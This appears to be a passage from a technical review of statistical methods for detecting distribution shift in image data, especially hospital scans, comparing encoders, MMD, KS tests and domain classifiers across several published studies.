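Self-supervised encoders learn without labels, for example by matching two crops of the same image or filling in hidden patches. Their features don't depend on a list of classes, but they still depend on the choice of training images. In Kabra and Balakrishnan's test, SwAV, which learned from ImageNet without its labels, was about as sensitive to hats as Inception.

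The training task matters too. Some methods alter an image's colours or crop it, and train the network to give both versions the same features. Stein and colleagues note that such networks tend to become insensitive to those alterations. An encoder trained to ignore colour changes would be a poor choice for detecting a scanner's tint. Encoders trained to fill in hidden patches were more sensitive to texture and shape and less sensitive to the main object, so they may suit a check on scanners better. DINOv2 captured both the main objects and the overall structure of the image, so it is a sensible general choice for photographs.

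*M3-Score* (2026) points out that Inception and CLIP were both trained on natural images, which look very different from radiology scans. Encoders trained on medical images may be better for medical images. The pathology encoders in the Stockholm study were poor at ignoring which scanner produced an image. This is a weakness in diagnosis, but it makes their features a promising way to detect a change of scanner.

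An autoencoder compresses an image to a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the image from them. It needs no labels, and a hospital can train one on its own scans. But it is usually trained to reduce pixel error, so it mainly keeps what affects many pixels, such as brightness, position and large structures. A lesion six pixels wide adds little to that error, so the autoencoder may leave it out. Pixel distance has much the same weakness.

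An encoder with random weights needs no training. A random linear encoder with enough outputs roughly preserves the distances between images, so it saves computation but has the same faults as pixel distance. A random convolutional network applies small random filters across the image and responds to edges and textures. Neither has learned to ignore harmless variation or emphasise medically important details.

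### Choosing a distance

With a few hundred images per set, a fixed encoder and a permutation test based on KID or Gaussian-kernel MMD are a reasonable start. FID can also work if PCA first reduces the number of features to well below the number of images. If a team expects changes in spread, such as a loss of variety among patients, it helps to add a statistic designed to detect them. Training a domain classifier or a deep kernel is risky with so few images unless the shift is large.

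With several thousand images, the trained methods become more attractive, particularly when the kind of change is unknown. MIND is also a good option at around 5,000 images and is quick to compute. FID on all 2,048 features only makes sense as a standalone number above about 20,000 images, and even then it is mainly useful for comparison with published values.

A team needs a p-value to decide whether anything has changed. If it wants to track the size of a shift from month to month, it must use the same encoder, image processing and number of images each time. Distances between random subsets of the reference set, each containing that same number of images, provide a baseline. If such subsets are typically 3 units apart, a target set at a distance of 3.2 is unremarkable, while one at 12 is worth investigating.

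A network's own features are the best basis for testing whether a shift could affect that network, but a separate encoder can detect changes that the network ignores. A team can use both if it applies a Bonferroni correction for the two tests.

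## Experiments with artificially shifted images

Researchers can find out which comparisons work by deliberately shifting a set of images and counting how often each test detects the shift. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser et al., 2019) set the pattern for these experiments. Later researchers copied its design and used its most successful method as their baseline.

### How the experiment worked

The team used two image datasets, each with ten classes. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles of 32 by 32 pixels. For each dataset, the team fitted its encoders on training images, kept 10,000 validation images as reference data and altered the test images to make target sets of 10 to 10,000 images.

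Each method turned every image into a list of numbers and then ran a two-sample test at the 0.05 level. PCA, a random projection and two autoencoders (one trained, one with random weights) each gave 32 numbers per image. A classifier for the ten classes gave either ten probabilities (its soft outputs) or only the predicted class. Raw pixels served as a baseline.

The team compared lists of numbers using both MMD with a Gaussian kernel, which compares the lists as wholes, and a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on each number with a Bonferroni correction. They ran MMD on at most 1,000 target images because it requires a lot of computation. They compared predicted classes using a chi-squared test, which checks whether the class counts differ by more than chance would explain. They also ran a domain classifier test, training the classifier on half of the images and testing it on the other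 half.

The target sets contained ten kinds of shift. Three added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100. Three combined rotation, sideways movement and zoom, with rotations of 10, 40 or 90 degrees. One made adversarial changes, small pixel changes calculated to mislead the classifier. One removed images of the first class (the digit zero in MNIST, aeroplanes in CIFAR-10), and the last two combined a medium geometric change with a change in class frequencies. The team applied each shift to 10, 50 or 100 percent of the relevant images and repeated everything on five random splits of the data. Across MNIST and CIFAR-10, each method was therefore tested at each sample size in 30 trials per kind of shift, or 300 in total.

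### What the tests detected

The table gives the percentage of all these shifts that each method detected, by number of target images.

| Representation | Test | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft classifier outputs | KS | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Soft classifier outputs | MMD | 16 | 35 | 50 | – |
| Predicted class only | Chi-squared | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| Untrained autoencoder | KS | 12 | 33 | 56 | 77 |
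| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 20 | 43 | 61 | – |
| Trained autoencoder | MMD | 18 | 38 | 59 | – |
| PCA | KS | 11 | 36 | 54 | 63 |
| Raw pixels | KS | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 14 | 28 | 55 | – |
| Domain classifier | Binomial | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

KS tests on the classifier's soft outputs had the highest detection rate at every sample size from 20 images up. The theorem behind this method, black-box shift detection, covers only label shift, but nine of the ten shifts changed how the images looked. The result is useful to developers because anyone with a classifier already has access to these outputs.

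The choice of test also mattered. With 1,000 images, KS tests on the soft outputs detected 70 percent of the shifts, while MMD on the same outputs detected 50 percent. One likely reason is that a confident classifier gives most classes a probability close to zero. If a shift raises many of these probabilities from 0.001 to 0.01, they rank higher relative to the unshifted values, which a KS test can detect. But the distances between the images' lists of probabilities hardly change, so the Gaussian kernel used in MMD gives almost the same similarities as before.

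Across the other representations, the separate KS tests did about as well as MMD, which surprised the team because the Bonferroni correction is so strict. The domain classifier did badly with 100 images or fewer, when it had little to learn from, but with 10,000 it did better than PCA.

Detection rates varied far more between kinds of shift than between methods. The next table gives the rates in percent for the best KS method and the best MMD method. Each trial accounts for about 3 percentage points.

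| Shift | Soft outputs, KS, 100 images | Soft outputs, KS, 1,000 | Soft outputs, KS, 10,000 | Untrained autoencoder, MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, standard deviation 1 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Noise, standard deviation 10 | 13 | 23 | 37 | 30 |
| Noise, standard deviation 100 | 63 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Small geometric change | 30 | 70 | 93 | 63 |
| Medium geometric change | 67 | 90 | 100 | 70 |
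| Large geometric change | 70 | 97 | 100 | 87 |
| Adversarial change | 43 | 83 | 90 | 40 |
| First class removed | 7 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Medium geometric change, first class removed | 93 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Medium geometric change, only first class left | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Shifts were also harder to detect when they affected fewer of the images. With 1,000 target images, KS tests on the soft outputs detected 84 percent of shifts that affected every image and 54 percent of those that affected a tenth of them. The team suggests that outlier detection may work better when only a small share of the images is altered.

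### Why weak noise and missing classes were hard to detect

The weakest noise was barely detectable even with 10,000 images. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, as is usual, this noise changes a typical pixel by about one grey level. Suppose a pixel's brightness varies across photographs with a standard deviation of 60. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises that to √(60² + 1²), or about 60.01. Noise of 10 raises it to 60.8, and noise of 100 to 117. The paper's text lists the medium noise among both the easy and the hard shifts, but its detection rates clearly put it with the hard ones.

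The images contain enough information to detect weak noise, since the Wasserstein distance based on small image filters detected even weaker noise. Ten class probabilities or 32 autoencoder features evidently keep too little of that information. But if noise barely changes the class probabilities, someone who cares only about that classifier's accuracy probably doesn't need to detect it.

Missing classes were hard to detect for a different reason. Removing part of one of the ten classes hardly changes the class frequencies. The first class makes up about 10 percent of each collection. Removing a tenth of its images lowers that share to 9.1 percent, and removing half lowers it to 5.3 percent. If the classifier is accurate, the distribution of the probability it assigns to that class changes by about the same number of percentage points.

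A KS test can only detect a larger gap than that unless the target set is big. With ten outputs, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level for each test to 0.005. Against 10,000 reference images, the gap must then be about 12 points with 200 target images, 8 points with 500 and 2.4 points with 10,000. By this calculation, removing the whole class becomes detectable below 500 images and removing half of it at about 1,600, while removing a tenth usually goes undetected even with 10,000. The measured detection rates were 7 percent at 200 images, 33 percent at 500 and 70 percent at 10,000, which is close to the 0, 33 and 67 percent expected from detecting none, one and two of the three levels of removal.

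Even with an accurate classifier, a hospital should therefore expect to need thousands of images to detect a small change in how common a disease is.

### Two shifts that did no harm

Rabanser's team also compared unaltered images from COIL-100, which contains photographs of 100 objects from all sides. They used the views from 0 to 175 degrees as the reference set and those from 180 to 355 degrees as the target set. The tests detected a clear shift, and correctly detected none when the team shuffled the views at random. But the classifier was about as accurate on the new views as on the old ones, so the shift was no reason to stop using it.

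The tests also detected a shift between the official training and test images of MNIST itself, although that split is supposed to be random. Many of the images that the domain classifier identified most confidently were sixes. On average, the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. KS tests on the pixels of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The difference is hard to see and did not harm the digit classifier.

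A tiny p-value shows that a difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, not that it is large. The MNIST case also suggests that a team setting up a monitor should first compare its own validation and test sets, because a difference between them could raise alarms before anything changes in use.

### Labelling a few images to check for harm

Rabanser and colleagues proposed a way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. The domain classifier ranks held-out images by how confidently it assigns them to the target set. An expert labels the highest-ranked images, and the developers measure their network's accuracy on them. If accuracy is poor, they treat the shift as harmful.

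In the experiments, this check separated harmful shifts from harmless ones. It also approximated target accuracy well with 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than images, or 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 images. The team acknowledges that having someone available to label images correctly is a strong assumption.

The top-ranked images are not a random sample, so the network's accuracy on them can differ from its accuracy on the whole target set. Suppose a fault blurs 10 percent of a hospital's scans, and a network correctly classifies 50 percent of the blurred scans and 95 percent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 90.5 percent, but if the domain classifier ranks the blurred scans first, the check will measure about 50 percent. That result helps find the fault but is misleading as an estimate of overall performance. The check can also miss harm if the domain classifier ranks images by a harmless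 tint while the network fails on something else. It therefore makes sense to label some randomly chosen scans as well.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) try to avoid labels altogether in a later method, described in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. They train a network whose last layer has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. They then draw many versions of this layer and record the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the network's predictions. The monitor raises an alarm if that rate is unusually high compared with the rates on reference data. The method kept false alarms low under harmless shifts and was competitive with other monitors at detecting harmful ones. Its guarantee depends on assumptions about the shift and the true labels, which unlabelled data can't confirm.

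### A partial reproduction in 2026

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) independently checks the 2019 figures by repeating three of the methods: KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections, and MMD on raw pixels. The researchers, from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol and Istanbul Technical University, wanted to monitor a table of 137.5 million rows and first tested their software on the older image experiment.

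Most of the team's results agree with the original. The average difference across sample sizes was between 3 and 5 percentage points, depending on the method. The difference was under 1 point for MMD with 1,000 images and for raw-pixel KS tests with 10,000. Random projections agreed least, with detection rates about 14 points lower at both 10 and 1,000 images. The small sample may explain the gap at 10 images, but the team has no full explanation for the gap at 1,000.

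The reproduction also gives separate results for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which the 2019 averages combine. With 1,000 images, all three methods detected every combined geometric and class shift on MNIST, but only about 60 percent of them on CIFAR-10. MMD detected 60 percent of the missing-class shifts on MNIST and 27 percent on CIFAR-10.

On raw CIFAR-10 pixels, both KS methods detected none of the adversarial shifts, and MMD detected 7 percent. In the original experiment, KS tests on soft outputs detected 83 percent of adversarial shifts across the two collections. The contrast makes sense because an adversarial change is designed to alter the classifier's output while barely altering the pixels.

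Pullu's team did not repeat the tests that used classifier outputs, autoencoders or the domain classifier. Their reproduction therefore supports the baseline results, but not the claim that soft outputs are best.

The team also tried two methods that need less computation. One was an approximation of MMD whose computation time grows only in proportion to the number of images. It detected about as many shifts as the exact version and kept the false alarm rate near 5 percent. The other was a sliced Wasserstein test that used a fixed threshold instead of a permutation test. It gave false alarms in at least half of the comparisons without a shift.

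The method worked on the images but not on the retailer's data. There, the exact MMD software that had matched the 2019 figures raised an alarm at 98 percent of the positions where the team had injected no change. The team suspects a problem of scale and sampling, because the table's rows vary naturally and the sampling was uneven, but it has not established the cause.

### Larger images and newer networks

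In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) used soft outputs with KS tests as a baseline on harder images, from ImageNet, and with three newer networks. They report the AUC, which here is the chance that a shifted set of images scores higher than an unshifted one. With 500 target images, the baseline had an AUC between 95 and 99 percent, higher than the other older tests that compare whole collections of images.

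With only 50 images, Bar-Shalom's own test did better, scoring 94 to 95 percent compared with 82 to 89 percent. It sets ten confidence thresholds on reference data and raises an alarm if too few new images exceed them. The test would miss a shift that made the network wrongly more confident.

The ImageNet results also show that tests on outputs and tests on features detect different shifts. When the team shrank the content of each image to 90 percent of its size, KS tests on the outputs of one network separated the sets perfectly with 1,000 images, while KS tests on its features did no better than chance. For photographs of objects outside the network's 1,000 classes, features gave an AUC of 97 percent and outputs gave 70 percent, both with 20 images.

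*MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage in using a network's internal activity rather than its outputs. For each class, the method averages the activity of one layer over training images. It then measures each new image's distance from each average and runs the usual KS tests on the distances. Across five image collections, this detected 41 percent of shifts with 100 images and 80 percent with 1,000, compared with 25 and 59 percent for soft outputs. The difference was greatest for blur. When the strongest blur affected half of the MNIST digits, the inner-layer method detected it in 92 percent of trials with 100 images, and soft outputs in 5 percent. The method did not improve detection of label shift, as one would expect if the outputs already summarise the classes well.

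Test designers have moved to subtler differences, commonly those between ImageNet or CIFAR-10 and newer test sets whose makers tried to copy the original collection process. *DUAL* (2025) learns several kernels together and detected the ImageNet difference more often than earlier MMD tests. On CIFAR-10, two tests from *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) detected the difference close to 100 percent of the time and beat every competing method. The claim that soft outputs are the best general way to detect shifts is therefore out of date, though they remain a strong baseline that needs little compute.

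### What an average detection rate depends on

Artificial shifts let researchers control both the cause and the strength of a change, which comparisons between existing collections don't allow. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) reports that one network's accuracy on aerial photographs fell from 98 percent on its original collection to 84 percent on another. The collections differ in location, cameras and other respects, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one difference. Rabanser's team created its shifts artificially, so it could attribute each detection to noise, geometry or a missing class.

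An average over artificial shifts depends heavily on which shifts the researchers choose. The 70 percent detection rate of soft outputs at 1,000 images is the plain average of ten rates. If the team had tested only weak noise, medium noise and missing classes, the average would have been 24 percent. For the four largest shifts alone, it was 96 percent. The best-performing method can also change with the choice of shifts. On the three noise shifts, the untrained autoencoder with MMD detected 46 percent, compared with 40 percent for soft outputs.

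Arnal's team measured 25 percent for soft outputs at 100 images, against 47 percent in 2019, and the difference probably has the same explanation. They deliberately chose shifts ranging from almost undetectable to very easy to detect, and they say the precise averages are not particularly informative. In the feature tests described earlier, Chen also found that the best measure depended on the kind of change, and the pattern was much the same on a second collection with 200 classes.

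The images in the 2019 study were also tiny, and every change to their appearance affected the whole image. A medical scan has many more pixels, and the important change may be a lesion that covers a few of them, which none of the ten shifts resembles. A hospital choosing a test would learn more by altering its own scans in the ways it fears most, at realistic strengths, and measuring the detection rate for each change separately.

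## Hospital images resampled to imitate real shifts

A researcher can also create a shift without altering any images. Hospital archives often record the scanner, the diagnosis and the patient's sex with each scan, so the researcher can draw a reference set in which half the patients are women and a target set in which three-quarters are. The researcher still knows what has changed and by how much.

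This design limits how large the shift can be. Let A and B be the distributions of women's and men's images, and let the share of women go from s in the reference set to t in the target set. Then

P = sA + (1 − s)B and Q = tA + (1 − t)B

TV(P, Q) = |t − s| × TV(A, B) ≤ |t − s|

Raising the share of patients of one sex from 50 to 75 percent gives a total variation distance of at most 0.25, reaching 0.25 only if the patient's sex can be determined from every image. Even then, an ideal domain classifier could tell reference from target images with only 62.5 percent accuracy.

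Resampling can only reuse images already in the archive, so it can't imitate a scanner that the archive doesn't include. Properties are also correlated, so resampling to change one can change another. For example, a target set with more women may also contain more elderly patients, and a test may respond to their age.

### Why the mix of patients matters

The 2024 study by Koch and colleagues used 130,486 retinal photographs collected from 31,805 patients in California. The team first trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from 0 to 4. Grade 2 or above counts as referable disease, which a specialist should examine. The network found 66 percent of referable cases overall, but this share ranged from 50 percent for Native American patients to 79 percent for Indian patients.

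The lowest figure is uncertain because the test set had only 261 images of Native American patients. The reported accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply that 40 to 50 of those images showed referable disease, so the true sensitivity could easily be 15 points higher or lower. The gap between Indian patients and White patients, at 54 percent, is much more certain because each group's sensitivity is based on about 200 or more diseased images.

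Accuracy did not show this gap. The network classified 95 percent of White patients' images correctly, compared with 90 percent of Indian patients' images, because far fewer of the White patients' images showed referable disease and the network was nearly always right about those without it. A hospital with mostly White patients that relied on the validated sensitivity of 66 percent would expect the network to miss 340 of every 1,000 referable cases, but the network would miss about 460.

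Koch's team trained this network as a demonstration and say it would need recalibrating before clinical use. A better network might have smaller gaps between groups, but a hospital would need to check.

### Three tests on the same retinal images

Koch's team created shifts by drawing target sets entirely from one subgroup. They compared these with a mixed reference set using a domain classifier, MMD with a deep kernel, and Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) tests on the grading network's five class probabilities.

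The table gives detection rates in percent for the domain classifier and the deep kernel, by the number of images used for the test. Both methods were first trained on 1,000 other images from each set. The deep kernel needed too much memory for full-size images of 512 by 512 pixels, so the team shrank them to 96 by 96. They also ran the domain classifier on the smaller images as a control.

| Target set | Test | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
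|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other diseases | Domain classifier, full size | 36 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Domain classifier, small | 17 | 64 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| | Deep kernel, small | 11 | 26 | 40 | 79 | 100 |
| A single ethnic group | Domain classifier, full size | 39 | 72 | 84 | 88 | 93 |
| | Domain classifier, small | 38 | 68 | 78 | 82 | 89 |
| | Deep kernel, small | 11 | 34 | 35 | 70 | 100 |
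| Lowest accepted image quality | Domain classifier, full size | 14 | 47 | 81 | 96 | 100 |
| | Domain classifier, small | 7 | 23 | 45 | 66 | 98 |
| | Deep kernel, small | 8 | 12 | 15 | 15 | 42 |
| Women only | Domain classifier, full size | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| | Domain classifier, small | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| | Deep kernel, small | 8 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

The domain classifier usually detected shifts better than the deep kernel, especially with few images. With 500 images, however, the deep kernel detected every shift in ethnicity, including some that the classifier missed.

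The output test requires no training on target images. It matched the domain classifier when all the target patients had another disease, such as cataract or glaucoma. Both detected that shift every time with 100 images. Such diseases plausibly change the grades the network assigns. The output test was less reliable for most other shifts.

All three tests easily detected a shift to photographs too poor for a doctor to interpret, which the reference set did not contain. After training on only 100 images from each set, the domain classifier needed about 50 test images and the deep kernel about 200. The output test also needed about 50.

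The ceiling on total variation explains much of the difference between shifts. Patients with other diseases account for 10 percent of the reference images, so a target set of only these patients can have a total variation of at most 0.9 from the reference set. The ceiling is 0.6 for images of the lowest accepted quality, 0.4 for women and about 0.3 for Latin American patients, who make up roughly 70 percent of the collection.

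With 500 test images, the domain classifier detected every shift to White patients after training on 100 images from each set, and every shift to African or Asian patients after training on 500. It needed 2,000 to detect the shift to Latin American patients almost every time, and the other two tests missed it. A shift towards the majority group is also less likely to matter, because that group already contributes most to the average performance measured in validation. The network's sensitivity for Latin American patients was 66 percent, the same as for the whole test set.

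### Patient sex and image resolution

Human experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. Only the domain classifier detected the shift in patients' sex at a useful rate, and it needed 30,000 training images from each set to detect it 79 percent of the time with 500 test images. A clinic that photographs 20 patients each working day, with four images per patient, would take about a year and a half to collect 30,000 images. Missing the shift would probably have done little harm, because the network's sensitivity was 66 percent for both sexes.

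The control for resolution shows that the deep kernel's weakness was not mainly due to small images. On small images, the domain classifier still detected 98 percent of the quality shifts with 500 test images, compared with 42 percent for the deep kernel. With only 100 test images, however, lowering the resolution cut the domain classifier's detection rate from 81 to 45 percent.

With 1,000 training images, the domain classifier failed to detect the sex shift at either image size, so the table can't show whether resolution matters there. The 2023 preprint by Koch and colleagues has a clearer result, because the team trained on the full training data, about 78,000 images. With 100 test images, the domain classifier detected the sex shift in 78 percent of trials at full size and in 8 percent at the small size, so the features that reveal a patient's sex are evidently fine details.

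The choice of classifier also affects detection. When Koch's team replaced their 50-layer network with one that had four convolutional layers, the detection rate for the quality shift with 500 test images fell from 100 to 18 percent.

### Outputs and features compared directly

Roschewitz and colleagues asked whether a hospital should compare its network's outputs or the features of its images. They used two collections of chest X-rays, one of mammograms and one of retinal photographs from three countries. They changed the share of each diagnosis, scanner, sex or source by a chosen amount, usually without removing any group completely.

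The output tests were KS tests on the class probabilities. The feature test used PCA to reduce the features from a fixed encoder to 32 numbers, then computed MMD with a Gaussian kernel. Neither test requires training on the target set.

The contrast is clearest in PadChest, a Spanish X-ray dataset on which the network's task was to detect pneumonia. The table gives the shift detection rates with 1,000 target images that Roschewitz and colleagues reported in a reply to reviewers. This report adds an upper bound on total variation to show how large each shift could be.

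| Change in PadChest | Ceiling on TV | Outputs | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia rises from 4 to 20 percent | 0.16 | 100 | 65 |
| Philips scanner falls from 42 to 25 percent | 0.17 | 75 | 100 |
| Women fall from 51 to 25 percent | 0.26 | 5 | 100 |

The pneumonia and scanner changes have nearly the same ceiling, but the tests ranked in opposite order on the two. A pneumonia network concentrates evidence of pneumonia in its output, so one KS test there can detect a change in pneumonia. In the features, that change is harder to distinguish from everything else that varies between X-rays.

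The output test detected fewer than 5 percent of the shifts in patient sex across both X-ray collections, which is no better than chance. With 250 mammogram examinations of four images each, it detected 25 percent of the scanner shifts. Feature tests detected at least 80 percent, except when the encoder had random weights.

These results limit what one can conclude from the 2019 experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, in which tests on the classifier's outputs did best overall. Many of the shifts they tested involved rotating or heavily corrupting images, which readily affects a classifier's predictions, but a modest change in the mix of scanners or patients may hardly affect those predictions.

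Running both tests has little downside. On PadChest, the combination's detection rate averaged close to 100 percent across the three changes, compared with 88 percent for features alone and 60 percent for outputs alone. It was not the best method for every shift, because the Bonferroni correction makes each of its tests slightly stricter.

### The effect of the encoder

Roschewitz and colleagues tested five encoders with the same basic design. One had random weights, one was trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and one was the diagnostic network itself. The other two were trained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method, one on ImageNet and the other on the relevant type of medical image.

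The self-supervised encoders were clearly better at detecting subtle shifts. They detected 85 percent of the sex shifts on average with 250 X-rays, and all of them with 1,000. When the share of women in the second X-ray collection fell from 44 to 25 percent, neither the diagnostic network's features nor the supervised ImageNet features revealed the change, even with large target sets.

Training on medical images did not always help. The self-supervised ImageNet encoder sometimes did better than the medical one on X-rays and mammograms, especially when the shift was subtle or the target set was small. On retinal images, the self-supervised encoders did not differ significantly from one another, even though one of them, RetFound, is larger and was trained on many retinal photographs. A hospital can therefore start with an existing encoder instead of training its own.

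Roschewitz and colleagues explain the advantage by saying that a pneumonia network concentrates on signs of pneumonia, while a self-supervised network also represents features related to sex or scanner. One reviewer asked whether a self-supervised encoder might still miss some important property. The team answered that these encoders outperformed the supervised ones in all their covariate-shift tests. That is a good reason to prefer them, but tests on recorded properties can't show that an encoder captures unrecorded ones.

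### Working out what kind of shift has occurred

A hospital that detects a shift still has to decide what to do about it. If disease has become more common, adjusting the network's probabilities may be enough. If a new scanner has changed the images, the same adjustment can make the predictions worse. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore developed a procedure that labels a shift as a change in prevalence, a covariate shift or a mixture of both:

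1. Run the output and feature tests, with a Bonferroni correction. Stop if neither detects a shift.
2. Estimate how common each class is in the target set.
3. Resample the labelled reference set so that its classes have those estimated frequencies.
4. Compare the features again. If they no longer differ, attribute the whole shift to prevalence.
5. If the features still differ, compare the outputs again. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, report a mixed shift. Otherwise, report a covariate shift only.

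For the estimate in step 2, the team used class probability matching, which serves the same purpose as inverting the confusion matrix but uses the network's full probabilities. It looks for weights w, one per class, such that for every class i

average over target images of [p(i | x) / Σ_j w_j p(j | x)] = P_ref(Y = i)

Here p(i | x) is the network's probability for class i, and w_i is the frequency of class i in the target set divided by its frequency in the reference set. If pneumonia rises from 4 to 20 percent, the weights are 5 for pneumonia and 0.83 for its absence. The denominator estimates how much more common images like x have become, so dividing by it undoes the change. With the correct weights, the average probabilities return to the reference frequencies.

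The procedure correctly labelled 85 percent of prevalence shifts with 500 target images and 95 percent with 1,000. For covariate shifts caused by scanners or image sources, the average was 89 percent with 500 images, or 250 examinations for mammograms. Mixed shifts were harder to label, with an average of 85 percent with 1,000 images and a range from 75 percent for changes in sex and prevalence on PadChest to 100 percent for the retinal collections.

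The version by Roschewitz and colleagues in the 2025 MICCAI proceedings leaves out the second X-ray collection and covers fewer shifts. With 500 images, its averages are 91 percent for prevalence shifts, 87 percent for covariate shifts and 75 percent for mixed shifts. It also corrects the definition of label shift.

### Where the procedure can go wrong

False alarms stayed near 5 percent on most collections but were somewhat more frequent for mammograms. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute this to random differences between small samples with very unequal classes, but a statistical test should already allow for random differences. A more likely cause is that the KS test treats the four images of one examination as independent, although they show the same patient and usually get similar predictions. The team kept each examination's images together when shuffling for the feature test, but the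 standard KS test does not account for this grouping.

The prevalence estimate also assumes that each class still looks the same, which is part of what the procedure is meant to test. In the earlier invented X-ray example, a rise in scars alone made prevalence look like 30 percent when it was 10. After resampling to 30 percent, the reference set would still contain too few scars, so the feature test could correctly detect a covariate shift. But the network would flag the same share of both sets, so the outputs would no longer differ and the procedure would wrongly report a mixed shift.

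Using full probabilities offers some protection, because the estimate matches only their averages while the KS test compares their whole distributions. This may be why the procedure usually labelled scanner shifts on PadChest correctly, even though many of those shifts changed the outputs. A scanner that makes healthy patients' scores look just like those of ill patients could still cause the procedure to mislabel the shift.

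Step 4 attributes the shift to prevalence if the feature test no longer finds a difference, but with a small target set, the test may have missed a real one. A hospital that gets a prevalence result from 100 images should check some labels before adjusting its network.

One reviewer of the conference paper by Roschewitz and colleagues pointed out that the team hadn't tested whether labelling the shift led to better corrections. The procedure can't distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, because both count as covariate shifts. If the hospital collects scanner records and patient data, these can help tell the two apart.

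### Why the two teams disagree about kernel tests

Koch and colleagues found kernel tests weak, but Roschewitz and colleagues, who applied MMD very differently, found them strong.

| | Koch and colleagues | Roschewitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Trained for each comparison | Trained beforehand, then fixed |
| Kernel | Learned, using features and pixels | Gaussian, on 32 numbers from PCA |
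| Target images for training | 1,000 in the table above | None |
| Example of a sex shift | Retinal images, from 60 to 100 percent women | Chest X-rays, from 51 to 25 percent women |
| Sex shifts detected | 18 percent with 500 images | 85 percent on average with 250 images |

The sex shift had a higher ceiling in the retinal study (0.40) than in the chest X-ray study (0.26), but was much harder to detect. Chest X-rays show breast tissue and body build, whereas human experts cannot recognise a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. The rates in the last row therefore depend on the images as well as the tests.

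The kernel was probably also hard to learn. Koch's team trained it to maximise MMD itself, whereas its inventors maximised the ratio of MMD to its standard deviation. The team had found no benefit from using the ratio in earlier work. They suspect that the domain classifier did better because researchers have much more experience training ordinary classifiers. In the team's 2023 preprint, however, the deep kernel did well on pathology slides from different hospitals.

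The two studies' results agree more closely on output tests. Both studies found these tests useful when a shift affects the predicted disease, but not when it changes patient sex. In the retinal study, output tests also missed the shift to Latin American patients, so Roschewitz and colleagues overstate its results when they describe it as showing that output tests successfully detect the tested shifts.

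Neither study compared a domain classifier with MMD on self-supervised features. Roschewitz's team left the domain classifier out because it needs retraining for every new target set. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) recommends updating such classifiers continuously, because shifts can develop gradually. Until someone runs that comparison, MMD on self-supervised features is the more practical choice for routine checks.

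A hospital could also train a simple domain classifier on fixed self-supervised features. This would need far less computation than training a full network and might need fewer images, but neither team tested it.

### X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic

Resampled shifts are partly artificial, because a researcher decides which property changes. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a natural shift, caused by the start of the pandemic, in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, and a network that predicted 14 findings.

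The team compared 500 X-rays from one period with 500 from a later one. Each period usually lasted 30 days, with a 30-day gap between them. They moved both periods forward through the pandemic and repeated the comparison. A test that combined autoencoder features with the network's 14 outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The network's AUC, averaged over the findings, hardly changed.

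A stable AUC does not rule out new errors. AUC depends only on how the network ranks patients, so it needn't change when a finding becomes more common. Averaging AUC across findings can also hide a problem with one of them. The natural shift came from both the appearance of COVID-19 pneumonia in the X-rays and a drop in hospital visits for other illnesses, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

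Kore and colleagues also resampled their archive, using 4,000 images per set and replacing 5 to 50 percent of the target set with images of patients from one group. The combined test detected the change at 5 percent replacement for patients aged 18 to 35, but only at 30 percent for patients over 65. The team couldn't explain why sensitivity varied so much between groups.

Part of the reason is that the size of each change was measured by the percentage of images replaced, not by how much the group's share rose. Patients over 65 already made up 62 percent of the collection, so many of the replaced images would have come from that group anyway. Replacing 30 percent of the set raised their share by only about 11 points. For the youngest group, replacing 5 percent raised the share from 6 to about 11 percent, or nearly 5 points. Measured in points, the gap between the two groups is a little over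 two times instead of six. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because the test was also better at detecting extra inpatients, who made up 57 percent of the collection, than extra outpatients, who made up 19 percent.

Detecting a change in patient sex required many images. With 4,000 images per set, the test detected a shift only when images of men replaced 40 percent of the target set, which raises men's share by about 20 points if half the patients are men. With 500 per set, the p-value never fell below 0.1. Roschewitz's team detected sex shifts of a similar size with 250 target images. This suggests that self-supervised features are better than autoencoder features for detecting such shifts, but the comparison is rough because the hospitals and the details of the tests also differed.

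In the Canadian study, a test on the outputs alone was nearly as sensitive as the combined test. This seems to conflict with the PadChest results, but the outputs of a network that predicts 14 findings, including an enlarged heart, contain more information about a patient than the output of one that predicts only pneumonia. Output tests may therefore work better for networks with many varied outputs.

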